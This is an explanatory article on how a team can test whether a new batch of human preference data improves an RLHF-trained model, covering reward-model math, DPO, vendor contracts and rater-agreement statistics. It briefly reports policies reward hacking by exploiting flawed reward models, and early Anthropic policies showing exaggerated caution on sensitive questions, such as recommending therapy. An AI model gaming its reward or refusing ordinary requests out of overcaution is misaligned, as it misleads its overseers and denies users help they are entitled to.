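# Measuring whether added human preference data improves a fine-tuned model

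## What the question means, and the background it needs

After a language model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, its developers usually train it in how to answer. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and the developers use thousands of these judgements to change what the model writes.

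Human preference data is expensive, and vendors deliver it in weekly batches. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the price of one human judgement at about a dollar or more, and in some cases above ten dollars per prompt. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000, and the buyer should expect to throw away much of the early batches. By week four or five, the data is supposed to be visibly improving the model. The buyer then has to judge whether it is and decide whether to keep paying.

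A hypothetical team has 40,000 such judgements, has just received 10,000 more, and keeps another 2,000 out of training for testing. Whether the 10,000 helped is a vaguer question than it sounds, because of what happens to a judgement after a rater makes it.

### From a judgement to a score

Each item of preference data, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. Raters often use a finer scale than "A or B" (eight points in some early work), but developers usually reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser before training. The winner, or "chosen" answer, need not be correct. Lambert points out that a model can learn from two wrong answers as long as one is better than the other.

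From the pairs the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict human preference. It is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

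Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here is an example with made-up numbers. The prompt asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One answer says yes and explains in two sentences how to cool and reheat it. The other gives three paragraphs on the history of rice before saying yes. The rater picks the short one. An untrained reward model scores the short answer 1.2 and the long one 1.7, so the difference is −0.5, the implied probability of the rater's choice is σ(−0.5) = 0.38, and the loss is −log 0.38 = 0.97. (A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69.) After some training, the scores are 1.9 and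 1.1, so the difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, which has dropped from 0.62 to 0.31. Pairs that the reward model gets wrong therefore have more influence on the next training step than pairs it gets right.

Adding ten to both scores changes nothing in this calculation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, state formally that pairwise data can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. So if the reward model trained on 50,000 pairs gives higher average scores than the one trained on 40,000, that is not evidence that the extra pairs helped.

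### From a score to different answers

The model that writes the answers is called the policy. In standard RLHF the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that drifts far enough from its starting point will find answers that score well for bad reasons. So developers subtract a penalty for drift, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The quantity they maximise is

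average score − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference model

where the reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets how expensive drift is.

For a single sampled answer, the KL term is the log of the answer's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference. Suppose β is 0.1. If an answer scores 2.5 and its log-probability is 12 higher under the policy than under the reference, its net reward is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. A plainer answer that scores 1.8 and whose log-probability is only 2 higher has a net reward of 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so it ranks higher even though the reward model gave it a lower score.

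Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from pairs to policy without a separate reward model. The derivation, which both Lambert and Liu and colleagues give in full, starts from the same penalised objective. For any reward function, the best possible policy under that objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn the formula around and the score of an answer equals β times its log-ratio (the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

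DPO loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

In the rice example, the policy and the reference start as the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probability of the short answer has risen from −45 to −42, a log-ratio of +3, and that of the long answer has fallen from −49 to −51, a log-ratio of −2. With β at 0.1, the loss is now −log σ(0.5) = 0.47.

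But log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give the same loss. Both answers have then become less likely, the rejected one more so, and the probability has moved to answers that no rater compared. Lambert describes this as a known pattern in DPO training whose practical effect is not well understood. Some people cite it as one reason DPO does slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Many teams use DPO anyway because it is much simpler. They can still measure how well their model predicts people's preferences by using the log-ratios as scores.

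The usefulness of a batch of preference data depends heavily on whether it is on-policy, meaning that its answers come from the current policy or a close relative of it. (In reinforcement learning, the term is stricter and means only the latest version.) A reward model learns to tell apart the kinds of answers it has seen, but training keeps changing the kinds of answers the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the effect in a toy problem where the policy makes a two-dimensional choice instead of writing text. The reward model starts out accurate around the initial policy, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward first rises and then gets worse. Retraining the reward model with more weight on samples typical of the current policy fixed the problem. Text is much messier, but the mechanism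 doesn't depend on the choice being two-dimensional.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The data helped" can mean that the reward model predicts people's choices better, that the policy writes better answers, or that the gain was worth the money compared with what else the money could have bought. A manager who hears the sentence will probably take it in the last sense, but the engineer who said it may well have measured only the reward model.

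In the running example, the prediction claim is the easiest to check. The team trains one reward model on the 40,000 old pairs and another on all 50,000, then counts how many of the 2,000 held-out pairs each one ranks correctly. Suppose the count rises from 1,400 (70%) to 1,440 (72%). The team has not yet looked at any answers from a new policy. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls this gap "objective mismatch" because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately and then use it for something else.

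The prediction claim can be true even when the policy claim is false. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strong existing reward model in place of human raters, so that they could label any answer they liked. They then trained new reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. The mixtures ranged from only pairs generated by the policy they were about to train, a small model called Pythia-2.8B, to only pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

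| Source of the training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |

A team testing on UltraFeedback answers would have picked the reward model in the bottom row, which scored thirteen points higher there. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were strong on other models' answers but weak on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy. They tended to produce reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. If the invented team's 10,000 new pairs and 2,000 test pairs both contain answers from last year's model, the two-point gain may be real but may not improve the current policy.

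This can also happen when a reward model gives all the answers nearly the same score. One such model in the same experiment ranked every pair correctly, but the policy improved much more slowly under it than under less accurate reward models, because the training algorithm depends on the size of the differences between scores. A more accurate reward model is usually harder to exploit, but accuracy is too weakly linked to policy quality to replace a separate test of the policy.

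### Worth the money compared with what?

The price claim can be false even when the other two are true. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30, counting only the raters' labour. At that price, the invented batch would cost $13,000. They estimate that a synthetic pair, with answers from one language model and the label from another, costs about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. They then trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on either human or synthetic pairs and had a language model judge the results.

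Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and then it levelled off. On helpfulness, the better human dataset barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, it never caught up with synthetic data. Win rate here is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rate on summarisation was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds didn't beat spending it all on the better one.

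The study establishes that synthetic pairs are a serious alternative to a human batch at a hundredth of the price per pair, so a team that has never tried them can't say much about the value of human data. The study doesn't rule out buying human data, though. Its models started with no preference data, whereas the invented team already has 40,000 pairs and may well have used up the easy early gains. Spending the other $12,000 on more of the same synthetic pairs also looks like a poor choice, since the synthetic curves flatten before $1,000.

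The budget for preference data could also be spent on written demonstrations, where a person writes a good answer and the model learns to imitate it. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, varied the split between demonstrations and preference pairs over more than a thousand training runs. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. Larger budgets increasingly favoured preference pairs, and the split could matter more than the total. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. That comparison assumes both kinds of example cost the same, which they often don't.

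A team can also train a model without buying any labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, takes 75,815 prompts from an existing public dataset, ignores the human labels that come with them, and uses a freely available reward model to score all of the policy's outputs.

### The model the team would have had anyway

All three claims are comparisons, and last month's model is the wrong baseline. Although it is already trained and tested, a good deal besides the preference data has changed by the time a new batch arrives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production teams keep revising their preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models, so RLHF is an ongoing process and rarely a single pass.

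Suppose last month's policy won 50% of its comparisons against a fixed rival and this month's wins 56%. The team added the 10,000 pairs, but it also moved to a better starting model and fixed a fault in its training prompts. If those two changes alone would have raised the win rate to 55%, the new pairs added only one of the six points. Comparing the two months can also understate the effect of the pairs. If the win rate drops from 50% to 48% after a clumsy change to the training settings, but would have dropped to 45% without the new pairs, then the pairs helped by three points.

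The 55% and the 45% are the figures that matter here, and no team already has them, because they come from a model that it had no other reason to train. For the prediction and policy claims, that model is today's recipe run on the 40,000 old pairs alone, which the team can get by paying for a control run. For the price claim, it is today's recipe run on the 40,000 old pairs plus whatever else the $13,000 would have bought.

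## What to prepare before the data arrives, and when to check it

A control run requires a working training recipe, and a contract for preference data leaves little time to build one. If a team needs three weeks to train on the first delivery, the raters will have produced two or three more, probably with the same faults.

### A six-week contract

Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes how a purchase usually goes. The buyer first finds a vendor with available raters. Vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers, so a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches, however, to attract repeat business. The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions for the raters. Buyers need to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. A team that would rather wait and collect the data on its next model often can't easily postpone,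 because the vendor has already planned its workforce around the original dates.

In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, the early batches have the most problems because the buyer and vendor are still narrowing down what they want and how to get it. The buyer hopes to improve the model most in the later weeks. The example is one practitioner's sketch of a smaller contract, not a measured average, and Lambert notes that larger contracts vary a lot.

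The plan depends on the buyer supplying the answers that raters compare, because on-policy data requires answers from the buyer's own model. A prepared team trains on the first few deliveries, obtains a better policy, and has the raters judge that policy's answers for the rest of the contract. A team can't do this if its code can't read the files yet, or if it has no test it trusts to show whether a new policy is better. The vendor keeps delivering anyway, so in the last weeks the team is still paying people to compare answers from a model it has no confidence in. It also can't help the vendor improve the collection, because it doesn't know what is wrong with the data.

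### What to have ready

In the lecture on preference data, Lambert warns that even simple preference data is of little use to a buyer who doesn't already have a robust training recipe. In practice, this involves six things.

The training pipeline has to accept the vendor's format before the first file arrives. A rater may chat with the model for several turns and choose an answer at each one, with the conversation continuing from the chosen answer. The code then has to turn one conversation into several preference pairs, each with the earlier turns as part of its prompt, and leave those earlier turns out of the loss. It also needs a rule for ties and for degrees of preference. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They dropped every comparison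 where the rater had picked the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight. Raters for Meta's Llama 3 models could also edit the better answer, which produced three ranked answers instead of two. If engineers first learn of such details in week one, they will spend week two rewriting code. Requesting a sample file of fifty pairs before signing the contract avoids most of this rework.

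The team also needs a baseline that it can reproduce. In the running example, this means training with the current recipe on the 40,000 old pairs two or three times, using different random seeds, and recording how much the results differ. Without this, the team can't tell whether a one-point gain came from the new batch or from chance. Some tests are much noisier than others. During the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models, its developers tested each of 14 models three times. Lambert reports that the typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA (hard science questions) and 1.24 on AlpacaEval (an automated test of chat answers), but only 0.22 on MMLU (general knowledge). These figures include only the noise from testing, and retraining adds more.

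A fixed set of stable tests also helps a team find bugs in its setup before it blames the raters. Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU hardly change in this kind of training, so a drop of 10 or 20 points means that something in the setup is broken.

The team also needs sealed test prompts, which nobody trains on or looks at while adjusting the recipe. It should divide its data by conversation, not by pair. A conversation in the Anthropic data typically contains about four comparisons, so a random division of pairs would put turns from the same conversation in both training and test, and the reward model would already have seen much of the test. The 2,000 held-out pairs contain answers from older models, so the team should also set aside a random slice of each new delivery, as Meta did when it held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch it bought for Llama 2. The policy needs its own sealed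 prompts, which don't need labels. Only a few people should have access, since repeated testing gradually makes a test set less trustworthy.

Written instructions define "better" for raters. A good starting point is the set OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which explains in detail how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. OpenAI later took it down, but Lambert offers a recovered copy on the book's website. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own judgement. They did tell them that lying isn't helpful, but raters still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Trying the instructions on a few colleagues before the contract starts can reveal missing ones, such as an instruction to click the links.

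It also helps if the instructions stay the same. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that preference batches collected over several months worked together without conflict, and they credit this to stable instructions, which they changed only when the product required it. This is plausible, but they didn't test what would have happened if the instructions had kept changing.

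Raters also need a serving endpoint, a running copy of the current policy that they can send prompts to. In Meta's project, some raters judged the last answer in a recorded conversation and others chatted with the characters live. A team without an endpoint can generate answers in advance for recorded conversations, but it can't run live ones. The endpoint's speed matters too. At one stage, Anthropic's system usually wrote 16 answers and showed the one its reward model scored highest. Raters said this slowed their work, and the company raised their pay. If the endpoint isn't ready, the team will probably substitute an older model or somebody else's, and Razin and colleagues' experiment showed that a reward model trained on other models' answers can be very poor at judging the policy's own.

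Finally, every pair needs a record of who labelled it, when, and which model wrote each answer. In the Anthropic project, roughly 20 raters had produced about 80% of the data when the company reviewed its workforce, an average of 4% each. If one such rater turns out to be careless, a team needs rater codes to remove that person's pairs without discarding the whole dataset. Dates matter because the group of raters changes. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their raters got better as the project went on, which they say complicates judging whether the newer data was more useful. The source model shows which pairs are still on-policy. The vendor can supply all three fields as codes, without anyone's name, but the contract should require them because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

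### A rehearsal with free data

A team new to this should practise on public data before paying for its own. Lambert points to Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent public sets of human preferences. Anthropic's helpfulness data is older but suits a rehearsal because the company collected it in three stages. The first stage has 44,000 comparisons between answers from the original model. The second has 52,000, mostly from the slower system that picked the best of several answers, and the third has 22,000 from policies that Anthropic kept retraining. A team could treat the first stage as its existing data and 10,000 comparisons from the second as a new delivery, which closely matches the running example.

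The rehearsal works best if the team treats it like a real delivery. One person hands over the 10,000 pairs, and the team records how many days it takes to check the labels, score a reward model and train a policy. The same person then hands over a second delivery after secretly reversing the labels on a fifth of the pairs. If the team accepts it, the team would probably accept a bad delivery from a vendor too.

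A team learns from a rehearsal on a public dataset whether its own process works and how long it takes. If the vendor will deliver data weekly, a team that needs more than about a week to get from a file to a reward-model score isn't ready to sign. The rehearsal can't predict whether the vendor's data will help, because the answers in a public dataset come from other models. Little improvement in the policy is therefore not a reason to cancel the contract.

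### Which check is possible when

Some checks take days and others take weeks. The table gives rough timings for a six-week contract, assuming the team has prepared as described above.

| Check | Earliest result | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of pairs; look for missing fields, unusual raters and misunderstood instructions | Two or three days after a delivery | Instructions, raters, file format, acceptance of the batch |
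| Train a reward model with and without the batch | One to two weeks after a delivery | Mix of prompts, choice of models that write the answers, which batches to keep |
| Train a policy with and without the batch and compare the answers | About three weeks after a delivery | The model that raters judge, the last deliveries, renewal or stopping |

The policy check is slow partly because training takes time. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Lambert says that trying a range of learning rates with DPO took about 18 hours, spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. The reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least a day lost to technical problems. Comparing the answers takes even longer. A live test on users at Meta ran for seven days.

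Together, these times roughly explain why Lambert's buyer hopes for a visible gain by week four or five and not sooner. The first delivery arrives at the end of week one. Labels and the reward model then take a few days, the policy takes about a week, and comparing answers takes another week, with a few days lost along the way. The result is ready by about the end of week four, in time to influence the last two deliveries. The same process for the third delivery ends in week six, too late to influence any delivery.

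The quick checks can therefore save the most money. Suppose each week of the contract costs about $83,000 and the raters have misread an instruction in a way that makes every pair useless. If someone notices by reading pairs in the middle of week two, the mistake has cost about $125,000. If the team finds out only from a disappointing policy at the end of week four, it has cost about $333,000.

A small, early policy run on imperfect data is worth doing even if it can't yet show a gain, because it can reveal problems that reading pairs won't. When Anthropic collected data on harmful requests, it asked raters to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two answers, to see how badly the model might behave. The conversation always continued from the worse answer, so the data contained almost no examples of a thoughtful reply later in a difficult conversation. This gap would have existed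 even if every label had been correct. Policies from an early stage of the project then responded to all remotely sensitive questions with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more prompts about ordinary helpfulness, and planned to have raters pick the best answer in future.

The reward-model check is the best basis for changing the prompts. If the new batch improves predictions on coding questions but not on medical ones, the team can ask for different medical prompts or spend the money elsewhere. If a batch makes predictions worse, the team should review the instructions and raters again before training a policy.

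The decision to stop depends on the contract as well as the evidence. Before signing, a team should try to agree on a break point, for instance at the end of week three, when it has reward-model results for the first delivery and perhaps the second. It should write down in advance what result would make it stop, because a team that has already spent $250,000 will be tempted to see progress. Clear terms for accepting a batch also help. According to Lambert, some vendors have failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

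### How often four projects updated

Four well-documented projects followed quite different rhythms.

| Project | Preference data | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (2022), final stage | 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks | Roughly every week |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 14 weekly batches, over 1.4 million comparisons in all | Five successive versions |
| Llama 3 (2024) | New comparisons in every round | Six rounds |
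| CharacterFlywheel (2026) | Four batches from September to December 2024, 25 to 41 days apart | 15 versions in about 15 months |

Anthropic had the fastest cycle. Each round, the company mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave those policies to the raters. It often served several versions at once, partly to get more varied answers, since RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, and partly to compare the versions. When a rater chooses between answers from last week's policy and this week's, the choice is both a preference pair for training and a vote on which policy is better. Any team with two endpoints can do the same with almost no extra work, although it shouldn't rely on those votes alone if it also trains on them.

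For Llama 2, Meta received comparisons every week but trained only five successive versions with RLHF. The reward models could improve with each delivery, but the policy was updated only after several. The deliveries also grew from about 5,600 comparisons in the first to about 249,000 in the last, as more raters joined and got used to the work. The first four batches together contained only about 6% of the total, so an evaluation after a month would have covered very little of the data Meta eventually bought.

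Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it collected new preference pairs and demonstrations, sampled synthetic data from its latest models, and then trained again. Raters compared answers from two different models, and Meta made the prompts harder as the models improved.

CharacterFlywheel, the most recent of the four accounts, describes a Meta product that lets people create AI characters and chat with them, mostly for entertainment and company. The project started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Meta made seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the current version and asked trained raters to compare answers. It trained reward models on those comparisons and used them to produce the next policy through imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, with a small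 DPO stage for urgent fixes. A candidate that did well in internal tests then went into a seven-day trial on real users, typically with 10% of traffic going to the new version and 10% to the current one.

That trial gave Meta a direct test of the policy in every cycle after launch, which most buyers of preference data can't expect to have. But the test measured engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. A team whose model answers medical or legal questions can use the same schedule but should choose a different measure.

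These projects differed too much in their models, aims and budgets to show which schedule is best, but they do show that a team can receive data every week without training a new policy every week. For a team with a six-week contract, it seems sensible to check labels and retrain the reward model after each delivery, and to train a new policy once or twice, as soon as there is enough accepted data to justify it.

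### Stale data, and checking too early or too late

Preference data becomes less useful as the policy's answers diverge from those the raters compared. To test whether newer data helps more, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original model, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages of collection. They then trained a policy with each reward model, using identical settings. Raters clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. Both datasets were the same size, so quantity can't explain the difference. However, newer data may not be the only cause, because the mixture also contained a wider variety of answers and the later raters may have been better.

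Prompts can become outdated too. Nie and colleagues started two reinforcement learning runs from the same model, one using prompts from conversations with the latest version of the characters and the other using prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the run with recent prompts did 10.6% better on depth of engagement (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all) and 1.6% better on breadth (how regularly people used them). Each prompt included the conversation so far, half of it written by an earlier model. A policy tends to copy the style of earlier turns, so old conversations can move it back towards the style of older models.

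How quickly pairs become off-policy depends more on changes to the policy than on time. Pairs collected six weeks ago are still on-policy if the team has kept the same policy since, but switching to a different starting model makes all existing pairs off-policy at once. Off-policy pairs can still be useful. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs. A reasonable default for the 40,000 old pairs in the running example is to use them for the reward model but not for DPO.

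Staleness is a reason to check the data early, but a team can check too early. The first deliveries are small and contain many pairs that the team will discard, so a full policy comparison in week two will probably show no difference, even if the data is useful. The bigger danger is that the team responds by rewriting the instructions. If it does this after every delivery, each batch will follow a different definition of "better".

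Lower reward model accuracy on new data can also be a sign of progress. Anthropic's final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly from the first stage of collection, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to better answers, which are harder to tell apart. As the Llama 2 models improved, raters likewise marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal. A team that sees accuracy fall on each new delivery can test the old and new reward models on the same pairs before blaming the raters.

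Checking deliveries late costs more. Suppose a team leaves all six unchecked for three months and switches to a new starting model in the meantime. It has paid for comparisons between answers that its policy no longer produces. It can still add them to the reward model's training data, but if the raters misunderstood an instruction in week one, the error continued for all six weeks, and the contract is over, so the team can no longer correct them.

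## Checking the labels: rater error, disagreement and rater calibration

Suppose the 10,000 new pairs come from 25 raters. To measure how often a rater would choose differently on another day, or how often two raters would disagree, the team has to plant checks in the batch before the raters start work. Someone on the team can read two hundred pairs in a day and will notice missing fields, broken prompts and a few absurd choices, but can't measure either kind of inconsistency that way.

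### Four checks on a fresh batch

The team can include some pairs in which the better answer is known, for instance by putting a false date into one of the two. A rater who often prefers the false version isn't reading carefully. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, based its main results on labels that passed quality filters, including a question with a verifiable answer. The team can also pair an answer with an identical copy. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two answers were, included identical pairs as a check, and in one round 15 of 16 ratings of them were a 5 out of 5. These easy items catch people who click at random but miss a careful person who has misunderstood an instruction. To catch that mistake, an item has to test the instruction. If raters are supposed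 to open web links, for example, the team can pair a well-written answer containing a dead link with a plainer answer without one.

Repeated items test whether raters agree with themselves. The rater sees the same pair again some days later with the two answers in the opposite order, so a person who always picks the left-hand answer will contradict every earlier choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They kept their preference in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called an answer "slightly better", which is not much above chance, and in 34 of the other 46. The sample was small and the task was unusually personal (how a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone), but because of these results the researchers tested their models only on pairs labelled "much better".

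Overlap means that two or three raters judge the same pair without seeing each other's choices. It gives an agreement rate for the batch and, more roughly, for each rater. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs. One of them agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), and the researchers excluded that person. The exclusion is debatable, because some rater will always have the lowest agreement, and low agreement alone can't show whether the person was careless or had different taste.

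To detect drift, a team can keep a fixed set of old pairs and include some of them in every delivery. If agreement falls on new pairs but holds on the old ones, the new pairs are harder and the raters are probably fine. The vendor should also spread its raters across deliveries. If one group labels week one and another labels week three, the team can't tell whether a difference between those weeks comes from the data or the raters. As a rough indication of the effect, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that on one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for separate groups working on separate batches.

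For the running example, a reasonable plan might be 200 items with known answers, 200 repeats, second labels on 500 pairs and 100 old pairs. At $1.30 a label, that adds $1,300 to a $13,000 batch. These checks are enough to judge the batch but not to rank the raters. With 500 overlapping pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Each of the 25 raters takes part in only 40 of those comparisons on average, so the margin for one person is about 14 points and only very bad raters will stand out.

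### Calibrating the raters

Rater calibration, which means training and checking raters until they apply the instructions alike, should start before the first delivery. Meta made candidates for its Llama 2 data work take four tests. In one, they had to match the team's own preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions about answer quality. In 2022, Anthropic instead picked raters by the quality of their writing in spot checks and never filtered them by agreement, on the theory that data from a diverse crowd would be as worthwhile as a smaller, heavily checked dataset.

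In a simple calibration round, all the raters label the same 50 pairs, the team discusses the pairs they disagreed on, and someone rewrites the instruction that caused the disagreement. Everyone then labels 50 new pairs, because higher agreement on the first set would only show that people remember the discussion.

Raters who know that the vendor scores them on agreement may start guessing what their colleagues will say. If they do, agreement rises, but the labels reflect less of each rater's own judgement.

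### Putting a number on agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two people make the same choice. When Anthropic's researchers relabelled about 320 of their crowdworkers' comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which is poor. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs, so most agreement statistics try to subtract the agreement due to chance.

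Cohen's kappa does so for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Both pick the left answer 40 times and both pick the right answer 30 times. In 18 pairs only the first rater picks left, and in 12 only the second does. Raw agreement is 70%. The first rater picks left in 58% of pairs and the second in 52%, so if they chose independently they would agree 0.58 × 0.52 + 0.42 × 0.48 = 50.3% of the time. Kappa is (0.700 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.40.

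Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" as a small disagreement. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of one label. AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scales. In the example, alpha is 0.40 and AC1 is 0.41, so the choice between them makes little difference.

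The choice of agreement statistic matters a great deal when nearly every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Kappa was still zero, because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. Alpha would also be zero, whereas AC1 would be 0.995. This is mostly not a problem for preference labels if the team shuffles which answer appears on the left, but it remains one for yes-or-no questions such as "is this answer safe?"

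Meta reported AC2 for Llama 2 because it found the statistic the most stable across different situations. In the final comparison of Llama 2 with rival models, three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale, and AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. These figures don't cover the training labels. AC2 was lowest when the models were closely matched, such as Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and highest when one model clearly won. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for systems that write research answers, with human agreement rising when the comparison included only the most distinct systems but not when it included only the best ones.

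Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4%, and Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows more than two raters, was 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. A team comparing two batches should therefore do so topic by topic, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the mix of prompts for a change in the raters.

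### Why good models make labels noisier

As Llama 2 improved, its raters marked more pairs as nearly equal because they were often choosing between two good answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that leads by 0.2 points wins 55% of the time, so raters will choose the other answer 45% of the time even if they are as careful as before. In an example Wang and colleagues give from Anthropic's data, someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Ten reward models scored the two within 0.003 points of each other on average. Calibration won't make raters agree on that pair, and it isn't clear that agreement would be desirable.

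A "tie" option makes some of this noise visible. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, alpha among the five remaining raters was only 0.47, but in 63% of the disagreements one rater chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both raters picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. Falling agreement in later batches is therefore weak evidence against the vendor, unless agreement also falls on the old pairs or on items with known answers.

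### What noise does to a test

Let e be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one, and let a be the reward model's true ranking accuracy. The reward model matches the label in two ways. It can be right when the label is right, with probability a(1 − e), or wrong when the label is wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

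Label noise moves every measured accuracy towards 50%. If labels are flipped at a rate e, a true gain of g points appears as g(1 − 2e) points. The number of test pairs needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of the measured gain, so noise multiplies that number by 1 / (1 − 2e)². At a flip rate of 0.25, the measured gain halves and the team needs four times as many pairs.

The flip rate, e, can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from comparisons that two raters both label. If the raters have the same flip rate and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If they also pick left and right about equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals (1 − 2e)². Noise then multiplies the number of comparisons the test needs by 1/kappa.

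| Flip rate | Two raters agree | Kappa | Highest accuracy a perfect reward model can show | Share of a true gain that remains visible | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 0.64 | 90% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 0.15 | 74.5% | 0.49 | 85% | 70% | 2.0 times |
| 0.20 | 68% | 0.36 | 80% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 4.0 times |
| 0.30 | 58% | 0.16 | 70% | 40% | 6.3 times |

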